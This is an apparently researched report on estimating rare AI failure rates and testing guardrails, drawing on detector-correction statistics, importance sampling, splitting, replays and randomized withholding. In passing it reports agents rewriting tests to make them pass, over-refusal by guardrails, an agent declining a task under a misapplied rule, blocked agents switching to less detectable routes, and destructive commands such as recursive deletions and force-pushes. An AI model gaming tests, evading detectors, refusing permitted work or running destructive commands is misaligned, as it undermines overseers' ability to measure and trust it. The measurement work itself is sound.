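The gain from PPI++ can be small when failures are rare. In that case, Chen and colleagues' variance formula implies that the share of human labels saved is roughly the model's sensitivity multiplied by its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. With a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 50%, the saving is 40%, so estimating a rate of 0.125% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 12,000 human labels instead of about 20,000. The original version, with λ = 1, would save nothing here, because the model disagrees with people about as often as a failure happens. The detector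 that flagged 2,000 sessions has a precision of 20% and a sensitivity that may be only 29%. At that sensitivity, PPI++ would save about 6%.

Small samples can also make a wrong estimate look precise. If people label only 500 sessions, there is a 53% chance that their labels all match the model's, because disagreements are so rare. The original method then makes no correction and gives the model's own rate of 0.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points, when the true rate is 0.125%.

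A team that labels suspicious sessions first needs a version of the method that accounts for that order. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying these ideas to AI evaluation assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance, although some recent versions use earlier results to choose what to label next.

### Reusing old error rates

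Labels are expensive, so a team will want to use last month's to correct this month's flags. Whether this works depends on what has changed. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 0.125% to 0.25%, while the detector's sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 99.9%. The flagged share rises to 0.3%, and Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 0.25%. PPI++ with last month's labels and λ = 0.5 gives 0.175%, because it starts from the failure rate in those labels. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its larger variance.

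The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a wrong estimate if the detector's error rates change, and a guardrail can change them. Suppose a useless guardrail leaves the true rate at 0.25%, but blocked agents switch to less obvious routes, and the detector's sensitivity drops from 80% to 40%. The flagged share falls from 0.3% to 0.2%. With the old sensitivity, the correction gives 0.125%, so the guardrail appears to have halved the failure rate.

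*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents this kind of error in comparisons of language models. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge no better than chance. For one judge marking biology answers, this value was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying a single set of error rates to both models produced a comparison that favored the wrong model with high confidence. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in the error rates, so in some of Fiedler's simulations the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one.

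Evaluating a guardrail requires labelling fresh samples collected with and without it, then comparing the detector's error rates on the two before correcting the measured failure rates. Fiedler warns that similar error rates don't prove it is safe to use one set for both, because a small remaining difference can still change the result of a close comparison.

### How social platforms measure what they miss

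Social platforms have for years used samples to estimate the rate of rare failures, which they call prevalence. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), which describes Facebook's methods, defines prevalence as the share of content that breaks the rules and that enforcement missed. In this report's notation, that is *p* with the guardrail on.

Facebook's engineers worked with violation rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 and had about 1,000 human labels a day for each policy. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports that on many days reviewers found no violations, even though the company chose carefully what to send them. If the content were a random sample and the violation rate were 1 in 100,000, pooling 30 days of labels, about 30,000 in total, would still leave a 74% chance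 of finding no violations.

Bootstrapping, a common way to calculate an interval, repeatedly resamples the labelled data. If the data contain no violations, every resample has none, so the interval's upper limit is zero. Torabi and colleagues instead divided content into groups by risk score and used a Bayesian model for each group. For the rarest violations, Facebook reported only the upper limit of the 95% interval.

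The model's starting assumption affects that figure. With five groups, it has the same effect as adding a fifth of an imaginary violation to each. In a group of 6,000 labels with no real violations, this alone produces an estimate of about 3 in 100,000, which is higher than some of the rates Facebook wanted to measure. The assumption is cautious, but it may account for most of such a figure.

Pinterest has run a similar system every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, define prevalence as the share of views, so a post that a million people see counts a million times as much as one that a single person sees. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

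views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every viewed post some chance of selection, including those with a risk score near zero. The engineers then weight each selected post by the inverse of its selection probability to remove the bias. A worse risk model widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. Very uneven scores also widen the interval, because a few posts with large weights then dominate the result.

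Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled posts, which it found was about 15 times faster than human review and cost less than a tenth as much. The main danger is false alarms. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is harmless. Pinterest's engineers normally publish the uncorrected figure, but they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias relative to human labels approaches the smallest change they need to detect.

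Pinterest also treats any sudden rise as suspect. The model labels the same posts again, and experts check the posts that contribute most to the rise. Pinterest measures the model's error rates on posts from the same weighted sample, since conveniently chosen examples would probably include too few of the hard cases that get the most views.

Pinterest's prevalence figures correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a platform that relied on reports could easily misjudge a trend. Sampling also has limits. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* gives child safety as an example of a problem so severe and so rare that Facebook could not measure its prevalence.

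### Estimates for conversations with chatbots

AI companies have published a few estimates of this kind. The best known are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025).

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

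The message figure in the second row also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users to convert the user shares into 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods develop. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where false alarms can outnumber real cases. It did not report confidence intervals or its detector's sensitivity or specificity.

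Without those figures, a reader can't tell how far off the estimates might be. Suppose 0.07% is the share of users the detector flags. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of users and catches 80% of real cases, the true share is about 0.025%, or 200,000 people. If it raises no false alarms but catches half of real cases, the true share is 0.14%, or 1.1 million people.

False alarms also accumulate over a week. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, it will mistakenly count about 0.1% of people who send 100 messages a week. That is more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. A detector that checks messages one at a time will also miss some real cases because, as OpenAI noted in May 2026, signs of risk can be subtle or spread across several messages.

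The OpenAI percentages describe users, so they estimate how often ChatGPT has an opportunity to respond badly rather than how often it does. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80% in recent traffic, but it didn't publish how common they were before or after, so nobody outside the company can multiply the rate of opportunities by the rate of bad responses to get *p*. The definition of a bad response is also uncertain, because the clinicians who judged responses agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

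A newer estimate comes closer to measuring the failure itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The model rated 0.076% of them as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. It found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of the conversations (95% interval 0.045 to 0.052%).

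That narrow interval covers only chance variation in which conversations the researchers sampled. A cheaper model first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and in tests this step kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. If it kept 90% of the conversations with distorted beliefs, the corrected figure would be 0.053%, which is above the interval. Sharma and colleagues also regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound because people who act on bad advice may never return to the conversation to mention it. False alarms would instead make the figures too high. The researchers report that the rating model was within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but this doesn't show how often it rated a harmless conversation as severe.

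Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026), an April repost of a STAT article, still relied on OpenAI's October 2025 percentages, though it said they might be imprecise. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (October 2026) reports newer OpenAI figures from long simulated conversations about self-harm. Recent models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Those tests measure how a model responds once such a conversation is under way, so they can't update the estimate of how many users have one.

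## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

Facebook could not measure its rarest violations because its samples contained too few of them. Counting fails in the same way for an AI model that goes wrong once in a million runs. If the base rate is *p* and a team labels *n* runs, it expects *np* failures, and the standard error of its estimate is about 1/√(np) of the rate itself. To bring that relative error down to *e*, the team needs

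n ≈ 1 / (p × e²)

Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 10% takes 100,000 labelled runs. For a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, it takes 100 million, which would cost $100,000 even at a tenth of a cent per label. A team that accepts a 50% error at that lower rate still needs four million runs.

When failures are rare, small samples can't show which of two models fails less often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. Two thousand runs typically contain no failures, either before or after training. By the rule of three, either failure rate could be as high as 0.15%, so these runs don't show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish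 that it did.

Several methods need far fewer runs because they measure something commoner than the failure and calculate the rare rate from it.

### Making failures commoner and reweighting them

In importance sampling, the team runs an altered version of the model that fails more often, then counts each failure as less than one. Let P(x) be the probability that the real model produces run *x*, and Q(x) the probability that the altered one does. Let h(x) be 1 if the run is a failure and 0 otherwise. With *k* runs of the altered model, the estimate is

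p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Suppose the real model drops a database table in 1 run in 1,000,000 and the altered model drops one in 1 run in 100. If all the altered model's failed runs have the same weight, each counts as 0.0001 of a failure. If 10,000 altered runs include 100 dropped tables, the estimated rate for the real model is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million. The relative error is about 10%. Counting failures in the real model directly would take 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

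Suppose the real model also deletes a table's records one at a time in 4 runs per million, which brings the true failure rate to 5 per million. If the altered model does this in only 1 run in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 altered runs contain no such deletion. The estimate is then about 1 per million, five times too low, and the data contain no sign of the error. If one such deletion appears, it counts as 0.4 of a failure and raises the estimate to about 41 per million, eight times too high. The method gives the correct rate on average over many repetitions, but a team usually runs it only once.

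Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often five safety-trained models answer harmful requests. They started with ordinary sampling on 313 requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request.

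The researchers made harmful answers more common by adding a vector to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing. To keep the importance weights from becoming too uneven, they could also blend the altered model with the original, or switch back to the original partway through an answer. Most estimates from 1,000 altered answers per request agreed with the counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Those counts can't check estimates far below 1 in 10,000, because even if none of the 10,000 answers is harmful, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000.

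An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, so some of the 74% may be false alarms, which reweighting doesn't remove.

Another way to reach rare outputs is to sample selectively from the unmodified model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is hard to read. Their program cut a story at some point, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version with a bias towards difficult text. They used umbrella sampling, which means they repeated this at several strengths of bias and combined the results.

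The method reached text orders of magnitude rarer than 4.2 million ordinary completions did, using about the same number of generated tokens. Its estimates for the rarest text were rough, and doubling the number of steps changed some of them by nearly their own size, though Dorman and colleagues think they are probably of the right order of magnitude. The method is better suited to readability than to an all-or-nothing failure such as a deleted database. A readability score rises gradually, so the program can move towards difficult text in small steps, but an all-or-nothing failure needs a substitute score that rises as the failure gets closer.

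### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Splitting uses such a score to divide the path to a failure into stages, and multiplies the chances of getting from each stage to the next:

p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given the last stage)

Suppose a run must pass through six stages to reach a one-in-a-million failure, with the failure itself as the sixth. A tenth of runs reach the first stage, and a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next. The team starts 1,000 runs and saves the 100 or so that reach the first stage. It copies those to get 1,000 runs again, continues them toward the next stage, and repeats the process up to the sixth. This takes 6,000 partial runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. Counting failures in ordinary runs would take more than 18 million runs to match that. Copies of the same run tend to behave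 alike, so the real error would be larger.

The formula p = o × a × (1 − b) splits a failure into stages in the same way. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the team measures each one in situations that resulted from the previous stage.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known rates. They fed random text to language models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. For each kind of text, they used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true rates, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

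Importance sampling did best. Here it altered the inputs instead of the model, searching for text that made the chosen token more likely. A second approach split the activations from each run into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This approach assumes the two parts are independent and was less accurate, but it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

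Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the same test. Their score is the gap between the chosen token and the strongest competing token. The program repeatedly discards the activations with the lowest scores, then copies and slightly alters the rest, until the chosen token ranks first. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, which is as ambiguous as an empty incident log. Splitting reduced that problem, but it draws activations from a fitted distribution that may be wrong in the tails, and it may count activations that no text could produce.

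### Scoring an estimate of a rare rate

Whether splitting beat recombination depends on how the errors are scored. Squared error is nearly useless at these rates, since an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for a true rate of 1 in a billion is 10,000 times too high but off by only 0.00001. Wu and Hilton's measure compares the ratio of the two rates, but it is undefined for an estimate of zero. They avoided this problem by adjusting each method's outputs to fit the true rates, but a team would not have those rates in practice.

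Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite. For a true rate *p* and an estimate *p̂*, the loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α determines how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If ε is negligible, tenfold errors have these losses:

| | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
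|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| α = 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |

At α = 1.5, splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At α = 2, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release has reason to prefer α = 2, but should choose it before seeing which method does best under it.

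The reference rates are uncertain. At a true rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs contain about four occurrences, so the reference rate has a relative error of about 48%. Some of the apparent error on the rarest tokens therefore comes from the reference rates.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A failure can also be rare because only a few prompts provoke it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the failure. They then forecast how high the worst prompt's probability will be when there are many more prompts. If P is the highest elicitation probability expected among *n* prompts, their method assumes that for large *n*

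ln(−ln P) ≈ c − d × ln n

where *c* and *d* are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has an elicitation probability P of 0.01%, and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%. Then −ln P falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If it drops by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. Small measurement errors grow as the forecast extends to more prompts; if the second measurement had been 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 0.6%, less than a third as high.

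Jones and colleagues tested this method on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten.

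Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because that takes a single calculation per request. A model can give the same harmful information in other words, so its chance of revealing it is higher than the measured probability. The test requests and the forecast requests also came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change what they ask, as people trying to misuse a model will.

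### Measuring a failure that training has suppressed

ALE, the method that Reichherzer and colleagues developed, uses the training that made the failure rare. It requires the versions of the model from before and after that training, and has three steps.

1. **Amplify.** For each possible next token, take the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Adding α times this difference to the earlier model's log-probabilities, then rescaling, gives a family of models. At α = −1 it is the trained model, at α = 0 the earlier one, and at positive values a model pushed further in the opposite direction from the training, which should fail more often.
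2. **Locate.** Generate a small batch of runs at each of several values of α, without labelling them, and measure how far the outputs have moved from the earlier model's. This suggests where the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line, before it levels off near 100%.
3. **Estimate.** Label 1,024 runs at one point on that straight stretch. Counting the failures gives the rate there. The token probabilities of those failures give the slope of the line, which leads back to the rare rates.

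In the secret-token example, the chosen point was α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 runs failed, or 12.1%. The estimated rate at any other α is

12.1% × exp[−slope × (4.5 − α)]

If the slope were 1.6, the trained model would fail in about 18 runs per million at α = −1. If it were 1.8, the model would fail in 6 per million, so a modest error in the slope changes the estimated failure rate threefold.

The formula also determines the estimated benefit of the training, because the ratio of the trained model's rate to the earlier model's is exp(−slope). A slope of 1.6 implies an 80% reduction in the rate. ALE gives no extrapolated estimate when the slope is zero or negative, so it can't show that training made a failure more common. Even if the slope is positive at α = 4.5, the line may not keep rising between −1 and 0.

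Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and coding task, with failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. On 49 similar short tasks, using the same 1,024 labels on ordinary runs would have found no failures in 30 of the tasks. The 41 combinations include only those where direct counting found at least five failures, so the comparison leaves out failures too rare to count directly.

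The results below are for tasks where the model writes a whole function, and they include the two worst misses of that kind. The last column shows the results of applying importance sampling to the same labelled runs.

| Task | Failures in direct count | ALE estimate ÷ direct rate | Importance sampling ÷ direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later model | 21 in 175,104 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| Loading a YAML file, later model | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
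| Encryption, earlier model | 20 in 5,120 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| Signing-key size, later model | 18 in 200,192 | 1.86 | 0.80 |

Importance sampling underestimated the rate in the first row by a factor of about 77 because none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the amplified failures. This is the missing-deletion problem from the invented example. Where amplification reproduced nearly all the failing programs, as in the last two rows, importance sampling was more accurate than ALE's line. But a team can't tell which case applies without doing the direct count it is trying to avoid.

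Reichherzer and colleagues withheld ALE's estimate for one further pair of models under a rule that excludes cases where more than half of the amplified runs failed, a sign that the rate was levelling off. Without the rule, ALE would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. The researchers added the rule after collecting the direct counts for that pair, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would detect a bad estimate in a new case.

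### What the methods need

All these methods need a detector for the failure, and its misses and false alarms carry over into the estimate. For a failure rate of one in a million, the detector must wrongly flag far fewer than one in a million harmless runs.

In the YAML task, an executable test labelled the runs. Direct counts for the later models were 5 failures in 50,000 runs and 8 in 100,000. In all 13, the program loaded the file safely but didn't handle an error that it had to catch to pass the test, so the counts give the rate of an error-handling mistake, not of the security flaw the test was meant to find. Amplification also can't reveal a failure that nobody has defined, because the detector would label those runs harmless however common they became.

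Access is another constraint. ALE requires every next-token probability from both models, which developers have but customers usually don't. Dorman and colleagues' method can work with completions alone if the team can restart the model partway through a text. For an agent, restarting a run also means restoring its files, databases and credentials to the state they were in at that point, so the team needs a test environment it can copy.

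None of these studies tested an agent working through a long task with real tools. Importance sampling is harder on such tasks because a run's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the altered model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the whole run becomes about 21,000 times more likely. A few runs can then dominate the estimate.

The test prompts also have to resemble real use. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change its rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. A deployment rate is an average over the prompts users send, weighted by frequency. Suppose a team correctly estimates a failure rate of one in a million on its test prompts. If 1 real prompt in 10,000 is of a kind the team never tested, and the model fails on 10% of those, those prompts add 10 failures per million. The deployment rate is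 then 11 per million, and a more precise estimate on the test prompts would not correct the error.

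## Comparing runs with and without the guardrail

The rate at which an agent deletes databases with the guardrail in place, p(with), could be low because of the guardrail or because the agent would rarely delete a database anyway. Even a precise estimate of p(with) is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Calculating the guardrail's effectiveness, 1 − p(with) / p(without), also requires measuring p(without), the failure rate in runs that are identical except that they lack the guardrail.

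Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues make the same argument about whole models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). A model may look safe only because it lacks a dangerous skill, in which case testing it doesn't show whether its safeguards would hold in a more capable successor. They want AI companies to publish test results from before and after adding safeguards.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) tests guardrails for groups of cooperating agents. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded in only 0.1% of runs without a guardrail, so the benchmark couldn't show whether a guardrail worked. On another, attacks succeeded 44.6% of the time without a guardrail and 15.0% with the first layer of protection, a 66% reduction. The researchers also compared how much useful work the agents did with and without the guardrail, since one that blocked everything would stop every attack but also all useful work.

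### Replaying past failures

In a replay, a team takes a task that once went wrong and reruns it in isolated copies of the system, with and without the fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did this for five failures from his own repository. For each failure, he made two throwaway copies that could not send changes back to the original. One held the repository as it was just before the fix, and the other added only the fix. Both had the same neutral message in their version history, so the agent couldn't tell from it which copy it was in. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times in each copy. Together, the 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

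| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old counts in the documentation after adding an instruction file | Automatic check before saving to version history | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a newer entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Putting a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check before saving to version history | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
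| Wiping unsaved notes with "git reset --hard" | Hook that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task will take | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

In the first row, the check rejected the agent's work and listed the wrong numbers, and the agent corrected them. That is better evidence of the check's effect than the difference between 3 of 3 and 0 of 2, which has a p-value of 0.10. If the check had no effect and three of the five runs were going to fail anyway, all three would be in the copy without the check one time in ten. Three runs against two can't produce a smaller p-value, so the comparison could never have reached the usual 5% threshold.

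Three failures didn't occur in either copy. They may still be common, because three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Two of these replays also never triggered the guardrail, a hook that blocks the reset command in one and a check that rejects long dashes in the other, because no agent tried the command or wrote a long dash. Both copies also included a written ban on dashes.

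The reversed decision was a fairer test. The rule told agents to read the newest entry first, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in all six runs, including the three without the rule. This is weak evidence that the model no longer needs the rule.

The agent declined the fifth task because of a different guardrail, a written rule against non-essential work on tools when a deadline is close. The agent read the date from the computer's real clock, which made the deadlines in the old files look imminent. The same rule removed one run from the first row. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests giving the agent a false clock in future replays.

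He also replayed two of the tasks on older models. Sonnet 4.5 put a dash in one of three letters when the check was missing. Sonnet 5 wrote a dash once when the check was present, and the check rejected it. Sonnet 5's finished letters had no dashes in either condition, so comparing only finished letters would have missed that rejection. The rule about time estimates made no visible difference to Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it.

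If a failure doesn't recur in a replay, the newer model may have stopped making the mistake, or the reconstructed prompt may lack whatever triggered it the first time. Three runs per condition can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Placebos and repeated runs

Restarting an agent can change what it does even when nobody has changed the guardrail. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, deals with this by using a placebo. It replays a run up to a chosen step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It then repeats the procedure with the agent's original action. The estimated effect is

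success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If blocking a deletion leads to a good outcome in 8 of 10 continuations, and the placebo does so in 3 of 10, the block raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, not 80. In three of the eight successes, the agent would have recovered by itself.

Dhuri tested a written rules file against a placebo, a neutral file of almost the same length with no rules that a test could check. Codex CLI passed 99.0% of his hidden tests with no file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file, so the rules caused the drop, not the extra text. One rule required repeatable requests to carry a unique key, and Codex CLI enforced it where the task didn't require it. With the same rules file, the other three agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

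In the tests on his mock service, Dhuri also meant to do both the runs with no file and the runs with the rules file twice, once with his gate and once without it. A mistake in his script put the gate in front of all of them. He noticed more than two weeks after the runs had finished, so his gated and ungated runs were only loosely comparable. Checking that the guardrail is absent in the first few runs meant to go without it would catch such a mistake with little effort.

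In *Cortex*, Giampieri (2026) automates replays for the instruction files that coding agents read. His program alternates runs with and without an instruction, so that a change in the model halfway through affects both groups. When he measured one set of instructions twice, the pass rates differed by 3.3 percentage points, a difference that could easily have been mistaken for an effect in a single comparison.

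Cortex records whether each instruction reached the agent and whether the agent used it. If no run used an instruction and removing it did not hurt results, Cortex labels the instruction "unmeasured" and keeps it. If the same rule were applied to guardrails, "unmeasured" would be the right label for Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's reset hook.

If the agent used the instruction and removing it causes no measurable loss, Cortex deletes it. With three runs per task, this test is poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose an instruction prevents a failure that would otherwise happen in 1% of runs, and Cortex tests its removal on ten tasks. There is a 74% chance that all 30 runs without the instruction avoid the failure, so Cortex would probably delete a useful instruction.

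In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) used a larger sample. They ran Claude Code on each of 100 tasks three times with a set of 15 written guardrails and three times without, starting every run from a fresh copy of the same project. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as rewriting a test to make it pass, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, an effectiveness of 61%. Every task included a step meant to provoke such behaviour, so neither percentage measures how often it occurs in ordinary work, where the guardrails could also be more or less effective.

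Successful completion rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. If no run counted as both abnormal and successful, the share of runs where the agent behaved acceptably but didn't complete the task rose from 9% to 38%. Dai and Wang name excessive refusal as the main weakness of their guardrails.

### Withholding the guardrail at random

Replays cover only the tasks somebody saved or invented. To measure a guardrail's effect on real work, a team can use a script to switch it off in some low-risk sessions, chosen at random as each session starts. A detector that doesn't depend on the guardrail, such as a nightly comparison of a test database with its backup, then checks both groups for failures. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in difficulty, users and model versions, as well as in ways nobody has tagged.

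The team should count each session in the group the script assigned it to, even if someone later switched the guardrail back on. People would tend to do that in the riskiest sessions, and moving those sessions to the guardrail group would make the guardrail look worse than it is. Whoever reviews the detector's flags should not know which group a session belongs to.

The main obstacle is the number of sessions. Let p₁ be the failure rate without the guardrail and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

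n ≈ 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant is (1.960 + 0.842)², where the first number comes from the significance level and the second from the power. The bloomnet Gmail failure had a recorded rate of about 0.7% before its guardrail was added. Detecting a guardrail that halves that rate takes about 6,700 sessions per group.

| Situation | Sessions per group |
|---|---|
| The guardrail halves a 0.7% failure rate | 6,700 |
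| The same, but the detector finds only half the failures | 13,400 |
| The guardrail prevents 90% of the failures | 1,500 |
| The guardrail halves the rate, and the team includes only the one session in ten where the failure is possible | 630 |

The bloomnet developer, with 771 sessions in 100 days, would need almost five years to collect both groups for the first row. In the last row, the failure rate among the included sessions is 7%, so collecting the same number of failures takes a tenth as many sessions. Session tags that record opportunities make this reduction possible. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) gives a figure of about 700 runs per group for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5% with a one-sided test.

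Withholding the guardrail also causes failures. In the first row, the team should expect about 47 failures without the guardrail and 23 with it, so the experiment causes about 23 extra failures. Their total cost may be a fair price for the answer if each failure costs $10, but at $10,000 each it comes to more than $230,000. Switching the guardrail off in only one session in ten reduces the extra failures to about 16, but the experiment then needs about 47,000 sessions in total.

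Withholding the guardrail is unacceptable if a law or contract requires it, or if a single failure would cause irreversible damage or harm people who haven't agreed to the risk. Such failures include deleting the only copy of a company's records and emailing private data to a stranger. In these cases a team can still run replays on copies, with test accounts in place of real ones. Even in a low-risk experiment, the team should decide beforehand how many failures, or how serious a failure, will end it.

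An experiment on low-risk sessions measures the guardrail's effect in those sessions, and the effect may be different where more is at stake. If an agent keeps notes between sessions, a failure in a session without the guardrail can affect a later session that has it. The script then has to assign whole projects instead of single sessions, which usually takes more sessions. Because the same people work in both groups, the experiment can't show whether having the guardrail for months has made them less careful overall.

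### What block counts leave unknown

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also counted what his guard blocked in ordinary work. In 74 Claude Code sessions between 20 September and 14 October, it blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions, which remove a folder and everything in it. It also blocked all four force-pushes, which overwrite a shared version history.

The guard stopped 13 of the 19 deletions, but some of the 19 may have been harmless, because people use the same command to clear out temporary folders. If all 19 were dangerous, the guard stopped 68% of the dangerous deletions. If only five were, it could have stopped anywhere from none to all of them, since it let six commands through. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi extracted only counts from the transcripts, to protect his private data, so readers can't tell which deletions were dangerous.

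The counts also lack a comparison with runs that had no guard. The shared repository might have refused some of the force-pushes anyway, and an agent that couldn't delete a folder with one command might have deleted it with another. Finding out how many failures the guard prevented would require replaying the blocked commands in copies of the repository and folders and checking what they destroyed.

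The study is more informative about the problems guardrails cause. The guard matched the text of commands, so it blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm happened again weeks later. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also set a timer to fetch the latest versions of files in the background, so that agents wouldn't work on outdated ones. The timer kept running while agents were working, set aside their unsaved edits 197 times, and sometimes left them with conflicting files. He eventually added a lock to pause it.

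Written rules also have a downside, because the agent has to read them. Altogether, his rules grew from 4,921 words to 15,122 in 41 days, even though he cut the text by about a third along the way. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a system that writes rules for agents. On one set of tasks, the rules were slightly better than no rules at first, but became slightly worse as the number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. For most other combinations of model and task, the rules helped from early on. The system also used replays to decide which rules to drop. Of those it dropped, 55% had helped with the failure that prompted them but made the agent worse at something else the system was meant to protect.

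### Deciding about a guardrail that has never fired

The bloomnet guard against runaway loops had never fired in more than 470 sessions. Gutierrez Public Lab's *Guardrail architectures combining hard-block hooks with memory rules achieve higher reduction rates* (2026) recommends waiting for 90 more sessions without an incident, then removing the guard or reducing it to a warning.

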